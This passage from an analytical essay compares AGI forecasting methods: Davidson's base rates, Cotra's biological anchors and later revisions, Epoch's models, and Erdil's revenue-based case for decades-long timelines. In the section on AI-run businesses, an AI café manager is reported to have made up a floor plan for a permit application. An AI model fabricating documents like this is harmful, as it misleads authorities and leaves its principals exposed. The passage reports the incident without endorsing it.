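| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than 0.5 should succeed per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
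| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. In the simplest version of his method, a first-trial probability of 1/F means that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the first F − 1 years. After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next n years is n/(F + 69 + n). Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2.

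| First-trial probability | Chance in 2026 alone | By 2046 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 22% | 51% | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 11% | 30% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 5% | 17% | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 3095 |

The table also shows how little the 70 years of failure prove. Under Laplace's rule, they cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, so nearly all of the rule's low estimate comes from them. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370. A sceptic who puts AGI centuries away because the field has failed for so long is therefore relying mostly on a prior belief that it would take centuries.

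A forecaster must separately choose how quickly failure should change the estimate. Davidson does this with "virtual successes", imaginary past successes that represent the strength of the original belief. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. He prefers between a half and one, because a forecaster using ten would be too stubborn and one using a tenth would overreact to a fairly unsurprising run of failures.

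The start date makes fairly little difference unless early years count as much as recent ones. With the central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 4.2% if the count starts in 1956 and 4.8% if it starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Arguably, people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the chance to 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as about 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

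### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960 and they have far more computing power. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

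He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI needs. If each researcher-year counted as one trial, exponential growth in the workforce would concentrate the probability of arrival around a particular date, and someone that uncertain has no reason to favor one date so strongly. The yearly chance would also still be high after a thousand years of failure.

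The researcher-year version of the calculation adjusts for how fast AI research has grown. The American research workforce grew by about 4.3% a year over most of the past century, and Davidson treats this rate as typical of the projects he used to set his first-trial probability. He estimates that AI research has grown by 11% a year, so each year of it contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 160 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 new attempts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure.

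Faster growth in inputs raises the number of past failures as well as future attempts, which limits its effect on the forecast. If growth is steady from 1956 to 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast it is. The chance can be higher only if inputs accelerate or the forecaster disregards the early failures by choosing a later start date.

The computing power used to train AI might grow faster than it has in the past. On Davidson's assumptions, the largest training run grew by almost 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. Eleven came from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending, which rose from a notional $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. If spending reached $100 billion by 2036, training runs would grow by about six more factors of ten in 16 years, a yearly pace over 40% faster than the 1956–2020 average. If spending reached only $100 million,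 the pace would slow. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13% in the first case and 7% in the second. His overall figure for computing power is higher because it also draws on estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution, which are the basis of Ajeya Cotra's model.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start date of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
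| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All of these are chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. To combine them, Davidson gives each definition an initial weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that made AGI by 2020 more likely, since it didn't happen. His central estimate is 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

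The yearly chance of AGI implied by the central figures falls from about 0.5% to 0.2% after 2036. Davidson assumes that by then the AI workforce will be growing at an ordinary rate and spending on computing power will have levelled off. A boom in inputs therefore raises the chance of AGI in the early years without making AGI likely this century.

Tom Davidson's figures are easy to misquote. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as one trial. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise that chance to about 15%.

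### Objections to the method

The answer depends heavily on which reference classes the forecaster chooses. With calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/3,000, the lowest Davidson considers defensible, gives a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/50 gives 12%. The class he trusts most leaves out fields that tried and failed, although he tries to allow for this. His reviewers suggested quite different comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Davidson calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

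A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Treating 1957 as a year in which AGI might have arrived is indeed unrealistic. But Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. If the chance of AGI within the first century is held fixed, these models change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, requiring two achievements raises the estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%.

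Those models stay close to the original because they include no assumption about how many achievements remain. Even under Laplace's generous rule, three independent problems that were each still unsolved after 64 years of work would have less than a 1% chance of all being solved by 2036, compared with 20% for a single such problem. Knowing what AI still cannot do would therefore help a forecaster most, but the method excludes that information by design.

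The most serious objection in 2026 is that base rates ignore how capable AI systems already are. Someone relying on them alone would give AGI the same chance by 2046 whether today's systems could barely play draughts or could already do most office work. In 2021, Davidson thought his near-term figures were too high because the best systems were so far from AGI. In many areas, the evidence that base rates leave out now suggests they are too low. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and realistic office tasks fall short of AGI, but they are much better than seventy years of failure alone would lead anyone to expect.

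Davidson replies that the method provides a starting point, which the forecaster should then adjust using evidence about AI itself. He accepts that the method is of little use when that evidence is very reliable, just as nobody needs a base rate for the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. The evidence about AGI is far less reliable than that, so a starting point still has some value.

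### The pull on a median in the 2040s

Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Most of the drop is because five of the sixteen years have passed. According to Epoch AI, his original estimate implies an 11% chance by 2050. Together, these figures imply that, as of the start of 2026, the chance of AGI is roughly 7% by 2046 and 17% by 2100.

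Base rates alone suggest a median later than the 2040s, probably after the end of the century. Even Laplace's rule, which starts from a very optimistic assumption, gives a median of 2097.

A 7% chance of AGI by 2046 is odds of about 1 to 13. To raise that to even odds, and so bring the median back to 2046, the other evidence must be about 13 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. Systems like today's would be unsurprising 20 years before AGI, but people disagree about how often they would also appear in worlds where AGI is still a century or more away. Someone who thinks current methods lead most of the way to AGI would say rarely, and could easily accept a factor of 13. Someone who thinks AGI needs several undiscovered ideas would expect such systems in many of those worlds, and should stay closer to the base rate.

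A forecaster who has already made this adjustment shouldn't average the result with Davidson's figures, since that would count the same history twice. But keeping a little weight on the base rate is reasonable in case the evidence from current AI is misleading. When Epoch AI's staff rated five explicit forecasting models for trustworthiness, they gave 28% of the weight to Davidson's and 50% to Cotra's. That 28% is too much for a forecast made in 2026, which can draw on several more years of direct evidence about what AI systems can do.

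A weight of about 10% on the base rate seems defensible. If the example forecast did not already include the base rate, adding it at that weight would move the median from 2046 to about 2049 and the 90% year from 2126 to beyond 2200. A weight of 20% would move the median to about 2054 and put the 90% year centuries away. Even a small weight on the base rate therefore lengthens the late tail far more than it moves the central date.

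## Dates from estimates of the computing power required

A base rate doesn't account for how far AI has come or how far it still has to go. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to measure both in computing power. In her report on "biological anchors", she used the human brain and its evolution as guides to estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimated when a developer could afford that many. Her median was about 2050. Her calculation did more than any other to give mid-century dates a quantitative basis, although she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" when she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong.

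Cotra used "transformative" to mean having at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AXRP podcast, she described this as a tenfold increase in economic growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Machines that only complement human workers could produce that growth, so transformative AI is a lower threshold than HLMI and should arrive earlier.

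### From brains to a training requirement

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing one might indicate how much a machine needs. But it is hard to decide which computation to count. Cotra used six different answers, and she assumed the algorithms of 2020 for all six. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022) lists them with the weight she gave each.

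| Anchor | What it counts | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with the brain's processing power and one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
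| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement well above all six | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed for training from the amount a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performing 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 in that time. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason is that a low figure implied a substantial chance that a system the size of AlphaStar, an AI that played the computer game StarCraft,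 would already be transformative, and AlphaStar was not.

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search that produced the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any one time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from the brain's processing power and estimate how much experience a network of that size would need:

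training compute = operations per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. The number of data points grows with the size of the network, at a rate Cotra took from experiments on existing networks. She called the number of subjective seconds per data point the "effective horizon length". It is roughly how long a model must run before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. That might be the time it takes to read a sentence if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, but it could be years if the task is to run a company.

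Nobody knew what kind of task a transformative system would have to learn directly, so Cotra let the horizon vary from one second to a billion seconds. She called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters and a horizon of years, on the assumption that training resembles evolution, where feedback is sparse.

The cumulative weight of the anchors, counted from the lowest compute requirement up, passes 50% partway through the medium-horizon anchor, so the median requirement is somewhere around 10^35 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

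### Where the curves cross

Cotra expected three trends to close this gap. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Better algorithms would halve the computation required roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

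In the central case, Cotra projected that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would provide 4 × 10^26. If better algorithms halve the number of operations required every three years, one operation in 2025 achieves as much as about three in 2020, and the run is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2020. This adjusted quantity is called effective compute.

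Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.4 each year. By 2042 it reaches 2.6 × 10^33, and spending reaches its ceiling of roughly $360 billion. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 a year. It passes 10^35 in 2049.

A tenfold error in the computing requirement matters more once growth has slowed. Raising the requirement from 10^30 to 10^31 delays the date when developers can afford it by 2.7 years, from late 2032 to mid-2035. Raising it from 10^35 to 10^36 causes a delay of 4.3 years, to 2053. If hardware and algorithms also stopped improving in 2042, leaving only economic growth, each further factor of ten would take 78 years, and developers could not afford 10^35 until about 2165. This kind of model therefore produces a long late tail, because a requirement that isn't met while inputs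 are growing rapidly can take a very long time to reach.

Cotra's full model calculates the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the share of her distribution of computing requirements that a developer can afford by then. The chance is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, a median that Cotra rounded to 2050.

Replacing Cotra's trends with other people's gives very different dates. In 2022 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions close to some of Cotra's inputs, and Rose Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. With Cotra's training requirements unchanged, these trends moved the median date to about 2090, and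 the spending forecast had the largest effect. By 2023 their near-term forecasts of both spending and price were already too cautious. They had expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a more expensive one had already taken place. A dollar also already bought more computation than they had expected for 2024, and some of them had unknowingly used outdated prices.

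The model estimates only when a training run becomes affordable. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers would also need datasets, robustness tests and regulatory approval. She expected it to understate the chance by about 2075, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different route by then. She couldn't tell which error would be larger in the decades in between, so she used the output as a rough estimate.

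### The revision to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The first reason she gave was a change in what she was forecasting. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most of AI research and engineering would be enough, because it could quickly build better systems to automate the rest of science. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Programming also offers plenty of training data and quick feedback, which made short horizons more plausible. She added an anchor for a language model much like GPT-3 but closer in size to a brain.

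These changes can easily shift the date by a decade. In the worked example, lowering the requirement from 10^35 to the short-horizon figure of 10^32 moves the crossing from 2049 to 2038.

Cotra also found that she had overestimated the price of computation in 2020. The newest chip was two to three times more powerful than her reference chip, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of each chip's theoretical output rather than the third she had assumed. Together these made computation almost ten times cheaper than she had thought, which brings the date in the example forward by about three or four years. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. She now expected lucrative early systems to attract more research funding than her trend lines allowed for.

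Some readers thought Cotra's new curve fell too sharply after 2040. Her figures imply a hazard rate of about 6% a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 2% a year over the following decade. Cotra accepted that the numbers might shift on reflection but defended the pattern. She replied that the chance of success rises quickly while spending does, and that a spending boom can't continue indefinitely if it doesn't lead to transformative AI.

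She also acknowledged that she had a reason to change her dates too little, because a large change would make her earlier judgement look worse. But she noted that most of her social circle already believed in short timelines, and that she heard very little criticism from people who thought her dates were too early.

Cotra's dates have since moved earlier again. A later comment of hers implies a 25% chance by 2028 and even odds by 2031 or 2032, although for a considerably weaker milestone than transformative AI. Her 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and 11% by 2032.

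### Whether brains constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought the whole method was mistaken. Scott Alexander, who summarized the dispute in *Bio Anchors*, found two of Yudkowsky's arguments the most persuasive. One is that the amount of computation a brain does doesn't tell us how much a machine needs. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm shifts, which a smooth curve for algorithmic progress can't capture. Yudkowsky also thought the date was too late, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

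Epoch AI's guide partly accepts this last point. It treats the date as a "soft upper bound" because training one giant network is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, and any cleverer method would make the date earlier. The bound holds only if enough computing power is sufficient to build transformative AI. If some crucial skill needs training data that nobody can collect, or an idea that nobody has had, developers could exceed the required computing power and still not have transformative AI.

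Alexander revisited the argument over Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred. AI had improved mostly through larger training runs and more efficient use of them, much as Cotra assumed. The main exception came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but mainly because existing methods improved faster than she had projected.

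David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific weakness. Cotra estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide very little evidence about the algorithms of 2020. This objection seems right, and it is more damaging than a general complaint that brains and computers differ, because the model depends on an estimate of the computing power required with 2020 algorithms in particular.

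In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that networks make the best use of computation when they train on more data, relative to their size, than Cotra had assumed. Her readers disagreed about whether this moved the date later or earlier. If a network must be the size of a brain, it now needs more data and therefore more computation, so the date moves later. If it must instead reach a certain level of ability, it can do so with less computation, and the date moves earlier. The second reading is more sensible because ability is what matters. A method that gives a later date when training becomes more efficient is probably holding the wrong quantity fixed.

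Another common objection is that the range of possible compute requirements is too wide. Epoch AI puts it at 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, which is 28 factors of ten. Exponential growth makes this less of a problem, because effective compute growing 2.4 times a year would cross the whole range in 75 years. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. But the central estimate still depends on Cotra's judgement about how to divide 65% of the weight between three horizons.

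The framework lets people replace those judgements with their own. One reviewer on LessWrong argued that it doesn't assume computing power is the bottleneck. Someone more worried about data could raise the computing requirement and make it fall at the rate data collection improves. The reviewer also thought everyone should start from a version of Cotra's model instead of averaging its date with the dates from other methods.

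### Inputs checked against events

Five years of data show that most of Cotra's errors made her date too late. Alexander's comparison draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest runs | $1 billion by 2025 | Growth was close to the forecast |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | The rate was close, but the starting price was almost ten times too high |
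| Length of training runs | Left out | Longer runs added to the total |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Improves about 1.3 times a year | Improved about 3 times a year |
| Effective compute | Grows 3.6 times a year | Grew 10.7 times a year |

Cotra's model predicted the size of training runs well. Its original assumptions imply that the largest run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's figures show training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and applying that rate to GPT-3 gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025.

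Cotra's serious mistake was her estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency would improve. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a system that nobody has built. This adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that progress is faster at the frontier, where there is more left to improve. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

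The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two guesses. He was mostly worried about Moore's law and mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using fixed rates of progress instead of ranges. With ranges, the model would have given a higher chance of early arrival, and people could have seen sooner how much the answer depended on algorithms.

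Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Hadshar cites a 2022 Epoch analysis, which estimated that the computing power required was halving every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considered a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score a reasonable estimate, if perhaps slightly high. That figure shouldn't go straight into Cotra's model, because developers can lower the cost of a particular score by training for that sort of test without lowering the cost of general ability at the same rate.

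Even a threefold annual rate changes the result greatly. Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, published in 2023, allows AI to speed up its own development and gave a median of 2043. Crox reran it with Epoch's figures and got 2030. The simple crossing described earlier shifts in much the same way. The last column below starts from GPT-3 and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, which may well be impossible after about 2030.

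| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Crossing on Cotra's rates | Crossing at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2038 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2041 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2047 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2057 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2074 | 2037 |

A date of 2030 comes from replacing the trends while keeping the old guesses about how much computing power is required, so it isn't a corrected forecast. Those guesses remain almost untested. Effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against that anchor, but it had only 5% of the weight. The neural network anchors would get their first real test around the end of the decade.

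Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed, since AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI, but this seems premature. Cotra's horizon is how long a model must run in training before it gets useful feedback, and a model that learned from short tasks might still be able to do long ones. Effective compute also has not yet reached the amount this anchor requires.

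### Epoch's models and a date in the 2040s

Epoch AI's later model, the Direct Approach, estimates the computing power required from scaling laws rather than from comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws describe how a network's performance improves as developers train it with more computation. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default settings gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. The defaults simply extend past trends, and Epoch's staff did not offer them as their overall view.

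A newer Epoch model, GATE, links the growth of computing power to the automation of work. Ege Erdil, who discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, has a median of 2045 for the automation of remote work, so people who take compute-centred models seriously can still arrive at a date in the 2040s.

Forecasters with a central date in the 2040s need to expect a slowdown, a high requirement, or some obstacle that computing power doesn't remove. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7 times a year until 2030 and then only 1.7 times a year, the slower rate in the worked example. It would pass Cotra's central requirement of 10^35 in 2037 and the long-horizon figure of 10^37 in about 2046. Under her framework, this sharp slowdown alone therefore gives a median in the late 2030s, and a forecaster who wants to keep a median of 2046 must also assume a requirement about a hundred times higher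 than her central one.

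## The argument for decades rather than years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down and to meet obstacles that computing power alone won't remove. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, put his median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it within ten. When he and Matthew Barnett compared their views in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett thought Erdil's were the most conservative at Epoch. But Erdil mentions someone with an even longer timeline, the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks transformative AI may be more than a century away.

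Erdil's two figures imply that the yearly chance of AGI arriving is about 3.5% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second, so he thinks it could arrive before the 2040s.

The case for decades depends on four premises. Whole jobs require abilities that tests measure poorly. The inputs to AI can't keep growing at their recent rate much past 2030. AI systems that do AI research won't remove that limit. And a war, a bust or a deliberate slowdown will probably interrupt progress at some point.

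Ord reaches a somewhat earlier median, 2038, by similar reasoning. In his 80,000 Hours interview, published in August 2026, he lists 14 mistakes people make about AGI dates, nine of which can make AGI look closer than it is. The other five are about how people use forecasts: quoting a single year without error bars, dismissing experts who disagree, using one word for different events, treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing plans to avoid regret rather than to do the most good.

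### Erdil's extrapolation of revenue

No test measures whether AI can do every remote job, so Erdil uses a revenue trend instead. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, but Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. He assumes that AI will have automated remote work when its revenue reaches that amount. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

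Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Nvidia also seemed to be slowing in April 2025. Its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion a quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was falling. Erdil therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

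Nvidia has since sped up. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106% in a year. That is $385 billion at an annual rate, which has been rising by almost $50 billion a quarter. Restarting Erdil's extrapolation from there gives three quite different dates:

- If revenue keeps doubling every year, it reaches $20 trillion in early 2032.
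- If the next doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30% with each further doubling, it gets there in early 2042.
- If the slowing starts with the next doubling, it gets there in late 2048.

Erdil's method therefore still gives a date in the 2040s, but only because he assumes a slowdown, and the evidence that a slowdown had already begun no longer holds.

His choice of measure also favours a late date. Nvidia's revenue is what companies pay for chips, so it follows the spread of AI through the economy. A system that could do any remote job might exist for years before its owners earned close to the combined wages of everyone it could replace. If this diffusion gap lasts ten years, which is Alexander's median, a revenue date of 2042 would imply a capability date in the early 2030s.

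### What a whole job demands

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers have long been good at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things people find easy, such as seeing and moving about. Erdil argues that evolution shaped the brain for some tasks and not others, so machines easily outperform people only at tasks the brain was never suited to. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks with many steps. On this view, the last tasks to be automated will be those where machines have the smallest advantage.

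AI companies' training methods also favour some skills over others. Reasoning models improved at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model try a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Ord points out that an AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

These gaps have made several well-known researchers skeptical of current AI systems. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take a decade. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

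Karpathy changed his view of agents within two months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how Karpathy tried new coding agents that December and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed missing ingredients, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as he can tell, developers used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step until long tasks became feasible. This is the best objection to the premise, because useful agents arrived without an ability that critics had said they would need.

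Scores on office tasks have risen just as quickly. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI built with experienced professionals from 44 occupations, models complete specific pieces of work. In September 2025 the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. Those later graders were AI models, so the result may overstate Claude's lead, but less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers.

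Whole businesses have proved much harder than individual tasks. Wiblin collects several trials, with results up to July 2026:

| Trial | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine with $500 to start | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier | A good human player could make over $60,000 |
| A real café in Stockholm with an AI manager | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Most new cafés run by people also close within a few years |
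| A real shop in San Francisco with an AI manager | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months | Most of the loss was rent |
| AA-Briefcase, a month of office work with thousands of untidy files | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks | – |

The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs, although the café had nothing to cook them on. The shop's AI manager coped with daily operations but did almost no long-term planning, a skill for which training provides very little feedback.

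Five of the errors Ord describes concern this gap between tests and work. People assume that the current benchmark is the last one, extend a trend without knowing where the finish line is, expect all capabilities to arrive together, trust a model because it sounds impressive, and confuse intelligence with capability. To illustrate the last error, he compares a superintelligent system trained in a data centre to a brilliant graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but a poor choice to run Apple, because it would lack knowledge of the company, relationships and experience of past crises. He thinks gaining that experience could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This delay matters most for thresholds like the Forecasting Research Institute's, which compares AI with the top tenth of professionals, many of whom have decades of experience.

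The premise describes the systems of mid-2026 well, but it doesn't establish a delay of decades. The vending-machine result improved tenfold in a year, and Wiblin says the models have moved "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". He also says nobody has a measure that shows whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or messy ones. If messy work lags by five years, a forecast of 2030 becomes 2035. For it to become 2045, the lag must keep growing, or current training methods must be unable to produce some necessary ability.

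### Growth that can't continue past about 2030

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Several sources of that growth will run out. The world's AI computing capacity has been tripling each year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have partly made up the difference by diverting chip production from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects AI to absorb a huge share of all chips by 2030, leaving little to divert. One of the 14 errors Ord lists is assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate.

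Funding is also limited. Wiblin puts the industry's 2026 investment in AI at perhaps $600 billion. If this doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion in 2030, about 9% of today's world output. Suitable training text is scarce too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

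A simple model shows how such a slowdown affects a forecast. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 6% chance of producing AGI if earlier ones have not. Until the start of 2030, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. After that, budgets stay flat. The price of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, and at that rate a flat budget buys 1.4 times as much each year. If algorithmic efficiency then only doubles each year, because researchers have fewer new chips for experiments, effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year.

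| | Growth continues | Growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of AGI before 2030 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Yearly chance of AGI from 2030 | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| Chance by 2030 | 24% | 24% |
| Median | Late 2035 | Late 2044 |
| 90% year | 2058 | 2103 |

The slowdown delays the median by nine years and the 90% year by 44. Its effect depends on how far away AGI is when growth slows. If each tenfold increase had a 10% chance of producing AGI, the median would move by less than three years, from 2031 to 2034. If the chance were 4%, it would move by almost 17 years, from 2041 to 2057.

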